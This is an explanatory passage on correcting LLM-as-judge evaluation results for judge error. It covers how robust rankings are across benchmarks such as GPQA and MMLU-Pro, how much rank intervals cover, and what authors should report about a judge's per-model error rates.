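Some rankings are safe anyway because the models are far apart. Vossler and colleagues suggest checking this by gradually relaxing the assumption of constant error rates and seeing whether the ranking changes. On the science benchmark GPQA and two sets with human ratings, the rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95 between the original and relaxed versions. The correlation fell to 0.86 on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. The drop on MMLU-Pro fits Fiedler's finding that judges' error rates on that benchmark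 can differ between models. The number of scores can't explain the drop, because MMLU-Pro has only two.

Vossler and colleagues' method also gives more reliable intervals for a model's rank. On GPQA, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rank 89 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary resampling, which does not account for uncertainty about the judge. On Omni-MATH the figures were 74 and 37 per cent, so even the better intervals were too narrow. The underlying statistical model assumes conditional independence, but Vossler and colleagues expect some correlation to remain and rely on the relaxed assumptions to account for it.

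### What to report

Readers of an evaluation can check a corrected score only if they know what went into it. For models A and B, a sufficient account could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference | Majority of three pharmacists, who didn't see the judge's verdicts |
| Error of the reference | A more careful panel rechecked 100 random verdicts and overturned 5 |
| Sample | 200 answers from each model, drawn at random from its 10,000 |
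| Judge's error rates on model A | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80, each with an interval |
| Judge's error rates on model B | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70, each with an interval |
| Result | Observed and corrected pass rates, the method of correction, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from the labels |

Papers should report the error rates separately for each model because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can offset each other in a single net figure. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, but its net bias was only −4 points. The 24 errors may be an undercount because the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict.

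If *J* is low or differs clearly between models, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. For models A and B, that could mean publishing both pass rates without ranking them until the experts have labelled more answers.
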